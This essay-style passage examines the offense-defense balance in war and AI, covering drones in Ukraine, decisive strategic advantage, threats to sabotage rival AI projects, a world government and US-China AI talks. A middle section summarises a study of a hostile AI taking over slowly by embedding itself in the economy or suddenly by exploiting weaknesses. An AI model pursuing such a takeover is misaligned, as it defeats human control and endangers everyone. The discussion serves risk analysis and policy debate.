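If offense means taking land, drones do not seem to have helped it much. Russia seized large areas of Ukraine in the first weeks of its 2022 invasion, before either side had many small attack drones. In 2024 and 2025, when both sides had millions of them, Russia gained roughly 1 percent of Ukraine's territory or less each year. At that pace, capturing the rest would take about eighty years. By Western estimates, around a thousand Russian soldiers were killed or wounded per day for much of this period, or dozens for every square kilometer gained.

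Drones help explain the slow pace because they let defenders see and strike vehicles many kilometers behind the front, which makes it hard for attackers to gather forces for a breakthrough. But the front had already slowed by the end of 2022, and mines, artillery and shortages of trained infantry also hold attackers back. Drones have helped Russian attacks too, by cutting the roads that supply Ukrainian positions. The war is therefore good evidence against the claim that cheap drones make conquest easy, but weaker evidence that they make it hard.

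Strikes on distant targets have been much more successful. A Russian long-range attack drone costs very roughly $35,000, and a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs about $4 million. If one missile stops one drone, the cost ratio is below one hundredth. Ukraine has responded with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $5,000 and it takes two to stop a drone, the ratio rises to 3.5. The same attack can thus be offense-dominant or defense-dominant depending on what the defender uses to stop it. (These are approximate prices, and they leave out radar and crews. An expensive missile can also be worth firing if it saves a power station.)

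In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Some of the aircraft destroyed could carry nuclear weapons, though the operation took no land. Cheap drones may therefore matter most to great powers for attacking nuclear forces in the open. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that autonomous weapons could also strike command centers before a government could order retaliation. Such weapons would be of little use against a submarine in deep water.

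Larger swarms could change these results, since neither side in Ukraine has had enough interceptor drones to fill the air around every target. Cogan and Panda's conclusion that drones can help Taiwan against an invasion fits the ground war in Ukraine better than it fits the long-range strikes.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Drones and missiles have spread to many countries, which gives rivals time to copy or counter them. Advanced AI might not leave them that time. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish it from a lesser dominance in which a state could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberattack but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental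 work, could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage because it would speed up every kind of military research at once.

A published model of two rival AI systems shows what makes a lead decisive. It uses three lengths of time: how far the trailing side lags behind (*L*), how long it takes to build an attack (*A*), and how long it takes to build a defense (*D*). An attack permanently disables a rival that has not finished its defense. Because the trailing side starts late, the leader's attack succeeds if

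*A* < *L* + *D*

The trailing side can also win, if the leader spends its time building a defense and

*L* + *A* < *D*

For example, if one side trails the leader by 4 months, an attack takes 6 months and a defense takes 12, the trailing side strikes in month 10, two months before the leader's defense is ready.

| Lag (months) | Time to build an attack | Time to build a defense | Can the leader win by attacking? | Can the trailing side win by attacking? |
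|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | Yes (6 < 16) | Yes (10 < 12) |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | Yes (6 < 20) | No (14 > 12) |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | No (12 > 10) | No (16 > 6) |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | Yes (12 < 14) | No (20 > 6) |

With the times in the top row, defending is unsafe for both sides and the leader can protect itself only by attacking before month 10, so the first-strike advantage is extreme. In the bottom row, the leader can still win because its rival starts eight months late. This is true even though a defense takes half as long to build as an attack, which any ordinary measure would count as an advantage for defense. In this model, such an advantage keeps a divided world safe only if the lag is also short.

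The gap between today's developers is probably short enough for this to matter, if open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. That estimate, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only models that people can use, so it would miss a lead that a company kept secret. Nobody has a good estimate of the other two numbers, the time it would take to build a decisive attack and the time it would take to build a defense against one, because nobody knows what such an attack or defense would consist of.

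A state that leads in AI might not attack even if it could win. Suppose it values victory at 100, continued peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if it is more than 60 percent sure of success. If a failed attack would bring nuclear retaliation, which it values at minus 900, it has to be more than 96 percent sure. A secure second strike can therefore protect a state even after it has lost the AI race. Uncertainty about who is ahead also helps deter an attack, because a side that might be behind has to worry that its rival will strike first while it prepares.

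The model treats building an attack as a single task. Fearon notes that after a weapon is designed, factories still have to produce it and an army has to learn to use it, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb new AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Such delays would give a trailing rival more time, but they would also slow the rival's own defenses.

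Faster research would make a lead in AI matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI systems that do AI research on their own and speed up progress tenfold. An eight-month lag would then equal almost seven years of progress at the old pace. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage thinks that a fast race leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on both speed and openness, but a state that expects to win everything by being first has a strong reason to hide its progress.

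### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that is behind in AI and can't catch up could try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it succeeded, because they would be in danger whether it controlled its new AI or lost control of it.

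Sabotage could start with spying and escalate to secret tampering, such as corrupting the data or software used to train a model. If this failed, a state could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The proposal depends on attack being easier than defense. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

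"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments keep their AI projects vulnerable to attack, much as the superpowers kept themselves vulnerable under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. States would agree not to fortify their data centers, build them far from cities, and tell each other which actions would provoke which response. Inspections would help them tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. The paper describes the standoff as unlikely to last for decades, so the aim is to gain time for an agreement.

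Critics mostly accept that rivals would be alarmed but doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists several differences from nuclear deterrence, including unclear red lines, difficulty seeing what a rival is doing or who carried out an attack, and doubts about whether a state could retaliate. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to observe that progress reliably.

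The most serious of these problems is the need to observe progress, because sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow an attack that everyone has seen. Suppose a project becomes recognizably dangerous six months before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. A rival that needs three months to notice and two to decide and act sabotages the project with a month to spare. If faster research cuts the six months to three, the same rival acts two months too late.

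Mistaking a harmless AI project for a bid for dominance could be just as dangerous as missing a real bid. Suppose one of twenty large projects is such a bid, and spies detect 90 percent of real bids but also wrongly suspect 10 percent of harmless projects. They will suspect 2.8 projects on average, and only about a third of their suspicions will be right. A state that attacked on this evidence would usually hit a harmless project, perhaps in a country with nuclear weapons.

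Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that the right stabilizing measures are needed. This is a persuasive account of what frightened governments might do, but it does not show that the outcome would be stable, because the temptation to attack early also makes crises dangerous. Governments would be less tempted if they believed Fearon's argument that their nuclear weapons will keep them safe from a rival with better AI, and more tempted if they believed Pimpale's.

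### Using AI to stop a hostile AI

Sabotage is meant to prevent a dangerous system from appearing. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, examines whether AI systems that obey their owners could stop a hostile AI that already exists and is acting either for itself or for someone who wants to rule. The paper considers a slow takeover, in which the hostile AI makes itself useful throughout the economy before it strikes, and a sudden one, in which it exploits existing weaknesses soon after its creation.

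They rate biology as strongly offense-dominant today and computer networks as moderately so. They think attack may have the advantage in large-scale propaganda, and that the balance in physical attacks depends on the circumstances. These ratings are speculative judgments. Barten also acknowledged, after a reader complained, that AI had helped write parts of the study, so its arguments deserve more weight than its ratings.

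Their most original argument is that the law restricts defensive AI more than hostile AI. A hostile AI can steal money, break into computers and blackmail people, while a defensive AI has to obey the law because its owners are responsible for what it does. A private company could defend its customers' machines but could not enter anyone else's. A police system could act only within its own country and only after a crime. A military system could act abroad, but this might start a war. Defenders also have strengths, such as public trust and legal access to money and staff, so it is unclear which side would have the overall advantage. But borders make the defender's job harder, since a hostile system could operate from a country whose government refuses to let anyone stop it.

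Barten and Martin recommend several overlapping defenses, so that one catches what another misses. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But under what they call the single domain theorem, if the attacker can win in one field that is enough for a takeover, success in other fields doesn't help the defender. If defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each of five such fields, their chance of holding all five is only 77 percent. Barten and Martin leave open whether more layers help the defender more than additional routes help the attacker. They conclude that several competing powers could face an existential threat even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

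Better defense therefore does not always make states safer. Cheap interceptors would make Ukrainian cities safer, because the war there depends heavily on stopping attacks. Peace between nuclear powers depends on deterrence, which equally cheap interceptors against nuclear missiles could undermine if only one side had them. With advanced AI, the speed of change matters most, since both a new defense and a threat of sabotage are useless if they come too late. A power that falls a few months behind may be safe while progress is slow but defenseless once it speeds up, even if attacking is no easier than before.

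## Whether a unified world would be safer

Even if political fragmentation is dangerous, ending it makes sense only if the alternative would be safer. People have long disagreed about this. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a state ruling the whole world would become a soulless despotism and then fall into anarchy. Bertrand Russell argued in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, that the only permanent way to prevent great wars was an international government with a monopoly on serious weapons.

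### What a single authority could do

A world government could apply the same rules to every laboratory. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in some biological laboratories, licensing amateurs, and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own machines to make it. If these rules applied everywhere, a rejected buyer could not look for a country with laxer ones.

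A unified world could end races between states. A government without rivals could take ten years to test a dangerous AI system, because nobody else would finish first. It could also save much of what states now spend on arming against each other. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The safety benefits of unification are largest when attack is easy. If nothing can stop an epidemic once it starts, prevention has to work in every country, and it may take a common authority to make the last unwilling government comply. A country with careless laboratories is much less of a danger to its neighbors if clean air and quick vaccines can stop most epidemics.

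But a world government would also need worldwide, real-time surveillance, which Bostrom thinks is necessary to stop small groups. In some cases, the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone makes the dangerous invention. Without it, people would give up the advantages of political division and gain little protection against the attacks they fear most.

### Tyranny and mistakes without rivals

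A tyrant in a divided world has foreign enemies, and his subjects may be able to flee abroad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a free government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and that a tyranny has a 4 percent chance each year of ending, partly because of foreign pressure. In the long run, a country would spend 20 percent of its time under tyranny (1/(1 + 4)). If a world government were just as likely to become a tyranny, but without outside pressure a tyranny had only a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending, the world would spend about 91 percent of its time under tyranny (1/(1 + 0.1)).

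A good constitution might make a world government less likely to go bad, but it would have to cut the yearly chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4,000 to get back to 20 percent.

Honest mistakes could also last longer under a world government. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favor of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the idea of genes. Geneticists elsewhere continued their work, so Soviet biologists could learn from them when the policy changed in the 1960s. If a world government had made the same mistake, biologists would have had no foreign geneticists to learn from.

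### Europe's division and China's unity

Some historians think this freedom to work elsewhere helped make Europe rich. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), argued that European thinkers benefited from having many rulers but one intellectual community. No ruler could silence a thinker everywhere, and people read books printed in other countries. Galileo, for example, spent his last years under house arrest near Florence, but a printer in Leiden published his final book in 1638.

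Walter Scheidel went further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that Europe's later growth depended on the fall of the Roman Empire and on the failure of anyone to rebuild it. Writers who argue this way often contrast Columbus with the Chinese admiral Zheng He. Columbus could ask the Spanish monarchs after the king of Portugal turned him down, but no other Chinese ruler could continue Zheng He's voyages after the Ming court ended them in the 1430s.

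China's own history offers some support. *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (Hui 2008) describes China between 656 and 221 BCE as a system of sovereign territorial states similar to early modern Europe's. Confucius and many later philosophers traveled between its courts looking for a ruler who would listen. The state of Qin then conquered the others, and according to the traditional account, its emperor ordered most philosophical books burned in 213 BCE.

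But China also produced movable type, gunpowder weapons and the navigational compass under the Song dynasty, which ruled a very large state, although it had powerful neighbors. India was divided for much of its history without having an industrial revolution, and so was Europe for about a thousand years after Rome fell. Division was therefore not enough. Mokyr and Scheidel can accept this and still claim that division was necessary, but their claim is hard to test because industrialization began only once. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gave more weight to Britain's accessible coal and to Europe's access to land in the Americas.

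Division also led to wars such as the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, which killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. A similar rivalry with nuclear weapons or engineered germs could do more harm than any benefit to science would justify. The historical argument is therefore a good reason to expect a world state to become less inventive, but a much weaker reason to think that division is worth its risks today.

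### Easy conquest and the number of powers

The offense-defense balance may affect how many states survive, so people may not get to choose between unity and division. George Quester, in *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), was among the scholars who linked easy conquest to the growth of empires and strong defenses to the survival of small, independent states. If they are right, a world that stays offense-dominant may not stay divided.

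The Qin conquest seems to fit, because it followed the turn to mass infantry that Van Evera described. *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe*, from The Scholar's Stage, describes the same turn in Japan and Europe, where governments also centralized and the number of states fell. But China and Japan each ended up under one ruler and Europe did not, so the change in warfare can't be the whole explanation.

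Infantry and siege equipment also don't explain why Qin won, since its rivals had them too. Qin had reorganized itself to register and conscript its peasants, and its agents bribed ministers in other states to break up alliances. Mountains protected its homeland. An empire may therefore depend less on attack being easy for everyone than on one state being harder to attack than its neighbors. If every state were equally easy to conquer, a conqueror might soon lose its gains to the next attacker.

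Cannons provide a second test. According to one theory, they made local rule impossible in early modern Europe because only large states could afford an adequate defense. The historian William McNeill thought the new weapons made the Italian city-states and other small sovereign states insignificant. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that the number of states in Europe fell from about 200 in 1500 to as few as 25 in 1918.

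The new Italian fortresses complicate this account. Their low earthen ramparts absorbed cannonballs, and the website Weapons and Warfare credits them with preventing in Europe the kind of imperial unification that mobile siege guns brought to Russia, Turkey, India and Japan. Quester's idea predicts this result, but the fortresses were also very expensive. According to a textbook from Rebus Community, Florence annexed Siena when Siena could not afford to finish its own. Strong defenses protect small states only if those states can pay for them, so a high cost ratio can still lead to fewer powers.

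In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) tested the theory on European states between 1100 and 1790. The average state more than doubled in size after 1400, but only because a few became enormous. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Large states were also less likely to survive than small ones, and changes in warfare did not alter this. He thinks wealth explains the pattern, since rich towns could hire soldiers and buy guns. Venice, for example, had 60 percent more revenue than France in the fifteenth century.

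In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) objected that this test did not link the size of states to actual wars. They matched 346 interstate wars to border changes from 1490 to 1790. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, but the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 to 23 percent, as if Europe had gone from eleven equally sized states to between four and five. Large states gained the most territory, especially in wartime. Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully.

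The two studies are compatible, because a few great powers could grow while hundreds of tiny states survived between them. The second measure is more useful for a theory about the danger from great powers. But neither study measured how easy conquest was, so they show that war helped create large states without showing that cannons did. The timing after 1790 is better evidence for Quester. Fearon's account is that mass armies made conquest easier in this period, and Cederman and colleagues found that Europe consolidated even more dramatically than before. Nationalism is a rival explanation, since it helped unite Germany and Italy.

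If easy conquest does lead to empire, offense-dominance might eventually end fragmentation by itself, through war. That would be a terrible way to unite the world. Suppose a divided world has a 0.2 percent chance of devastation each year and a unified one has 0.05 percent. If uniting the world by force carries a 20 percent chance of a devastating war, it would take about 150 years for the lower yearly risk to make up for it. (These figures are invented too.)

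Nuclear weapons may also have stopped easy attack from leading to empire, since even a weak state that has them is hard to conquer. Quester's idea therefore applies to weapons that help an attacker take and hold territory, while weapons that only destroy may keep the world divided and in danger.

### Rebels, coups and small groups

A world government would turn wars between states into civil wars, which can be just as destructive. The American states had a common government in 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 took place within a single Chinese empire and, by common estimates, killed at least 20 million people.

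The Qin empire collapsed even faster. According to Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, the wars of the period seem to have led to unification, but the Qin dynasty ruled only from 221 to 206 BCE. It confiscated weapons across the empire and melted them down. Ancient historians wrote that the revolt against it began when heavy rain delayed a group of conscripts, who faced execution for arriving late.

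Unity would also make a coup more rewarding, because whoever seized the capital might control the whole world. A world government could divide its forces among several commanders or regions, as a federation does. This would protect it against a coup but make civil war easier. If attack were easy, the regions could come to fear each other much as states do now.

The outcome of a revolt depends on a separate balance between rulers and subjects. *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* notes that siege guns and the new fortresses shifted power within European societies as well as between states. Rulers understood this, and in 1588 Hideyoshi ordered Japan's peasants to hand over their swords and guns. In 1626 the French crown ordered fortresses away from the frontiers to be demolished because nobles might use them to defy it.

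In his 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that, as a general rule, despots tend to do well when the best weapons are expensive and hard to make, while cheap and simple weapons such as muskets give ordinary people a chance. Modern democracies are exceptions, since they have had very expensive weapons, but they still needed soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. A government using autonomous drones might not face such refusals, and automated surveillance could expose a revolt before it started.

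To stop every small group from using a cheap weapon of mass destruction, a world government would need an overwhelming advantage over its subjects, and a tyrant could use the same advantage to stay in power indefinitely. If subjects kept the means to overthrow a bad government, some of them might be able to use those means for mass murder. Courts and elections could restrain the government, but only as long as the people with the weapons obeyed court rulings and accepted election results.

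### Agreements short of unity

States have controlled some weapons without a common government. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to protect allies and the difficulty of making the material for a bomb. The treaty did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

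Inspections have had mixed success in enforcing the ban on chemical weapons. By 2023, governments had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, under international supervision. But Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the treaty in 2013. The treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated, has no inspection system.

Inspections are much more useful when cheating takes a long time. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes two years, they have a 99.5 percent chance of finding it before it is finished (1 − 0.8^24). If it takes two months, they have a 36 percent chance. Faster research could therefore ruin an agreement that once worked well, even if the inspectors were as good as ever.

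A few powers could also control a dangerous technology jointly. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear materials and plants, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept controls while the United States still had bombs.

A similar disagreement came up eighty years later. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. In November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but announced no concrete arms control agreement. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China wants them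 to make large cuts first.

World government was not on the agenda when Trump, Xi and Putin held talks on nuclear risks. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump said the three would discuss protecting their sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations" such as the International Criminal Court.

### What the United States and China agreed on AI

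Joint control of AI could start with the governments of the United States and China, because the two countries have most of the computing power for the most advanced systems. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The talks also aim to share good practices for testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

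After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. He added that the agreement would not affect their competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account was more general. The news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

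TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. It would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether an officer has considered an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. The incident channel is more promising, because both governments benefit if it prevents them from mistaking an accident for an attack. None of these steps limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

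Two governments that did agree on such limits could try to impose them on everyone else. This would require fewer signatures than a world treaty and leave each power with a rival to restrain it. But other countries would have no say, and the arrangement could become a singleton if one partner pulled far ahead. Its supporters might answer that advanced AI could create so much wealth that even selfish rulers could afford to keep everyone comfortable. Even so, nobody could force those rulers to share it.

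Control would also get harder with time. If the computing power needed to match an older model keeps halving every eight months, a system that now takes $1 billion worth of computing power would take about $250,000 worth in eight years. Two governments can watch a few dozen giant data centers, but they would need something close to the surveillance Bostrom describes to watch everyone with $250,000.

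### Where partial coordination is enough

Partial coordination works best when harm adds up gradually. If the countries that produce 90 percent of greenhouse gases cut their emissions to almost nothing, the remaining emissions do much less damage. But if the countries with 90 percent of the world's laboratories stop anyone there from making a deadly germ, a germ made in one of the other laboratories can still cause a pandemic.

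| Danger | Would partial coordination be enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war by false alarm | It would greatly reduce the risk | Only nine governments have to communicate |
| Nuclear weapons in many more countries | Mostly | Bombs need rare material and large plants that inspectors can find |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Probably, while nobody can make them | Governments give up little by agreeing to a ban |
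| Dangerous AI that needs giant data centers | Possibly, for some years | Two countries have most of the computing power, but costs are falling |
| A deadly germ that a small group can make | No, unless physical defenses are good | One careless country is enough |
| An AI lead that becomes decisive within months | No, unless inspectors can detect it very quickly | A violation could succeed before anyone responds |

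Even in the last two cases, there may be alternatives to a world government. Cleaning the air could keep many germs from spreading without anyone policing every laboratory, and a strong coalition might force one careless country to accept inspections. A rapid lead in AI is harder to address because the leading country may be too powerful to coerce. A world government could prevent such a race only if it existed before the race began. So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but continue to compete.
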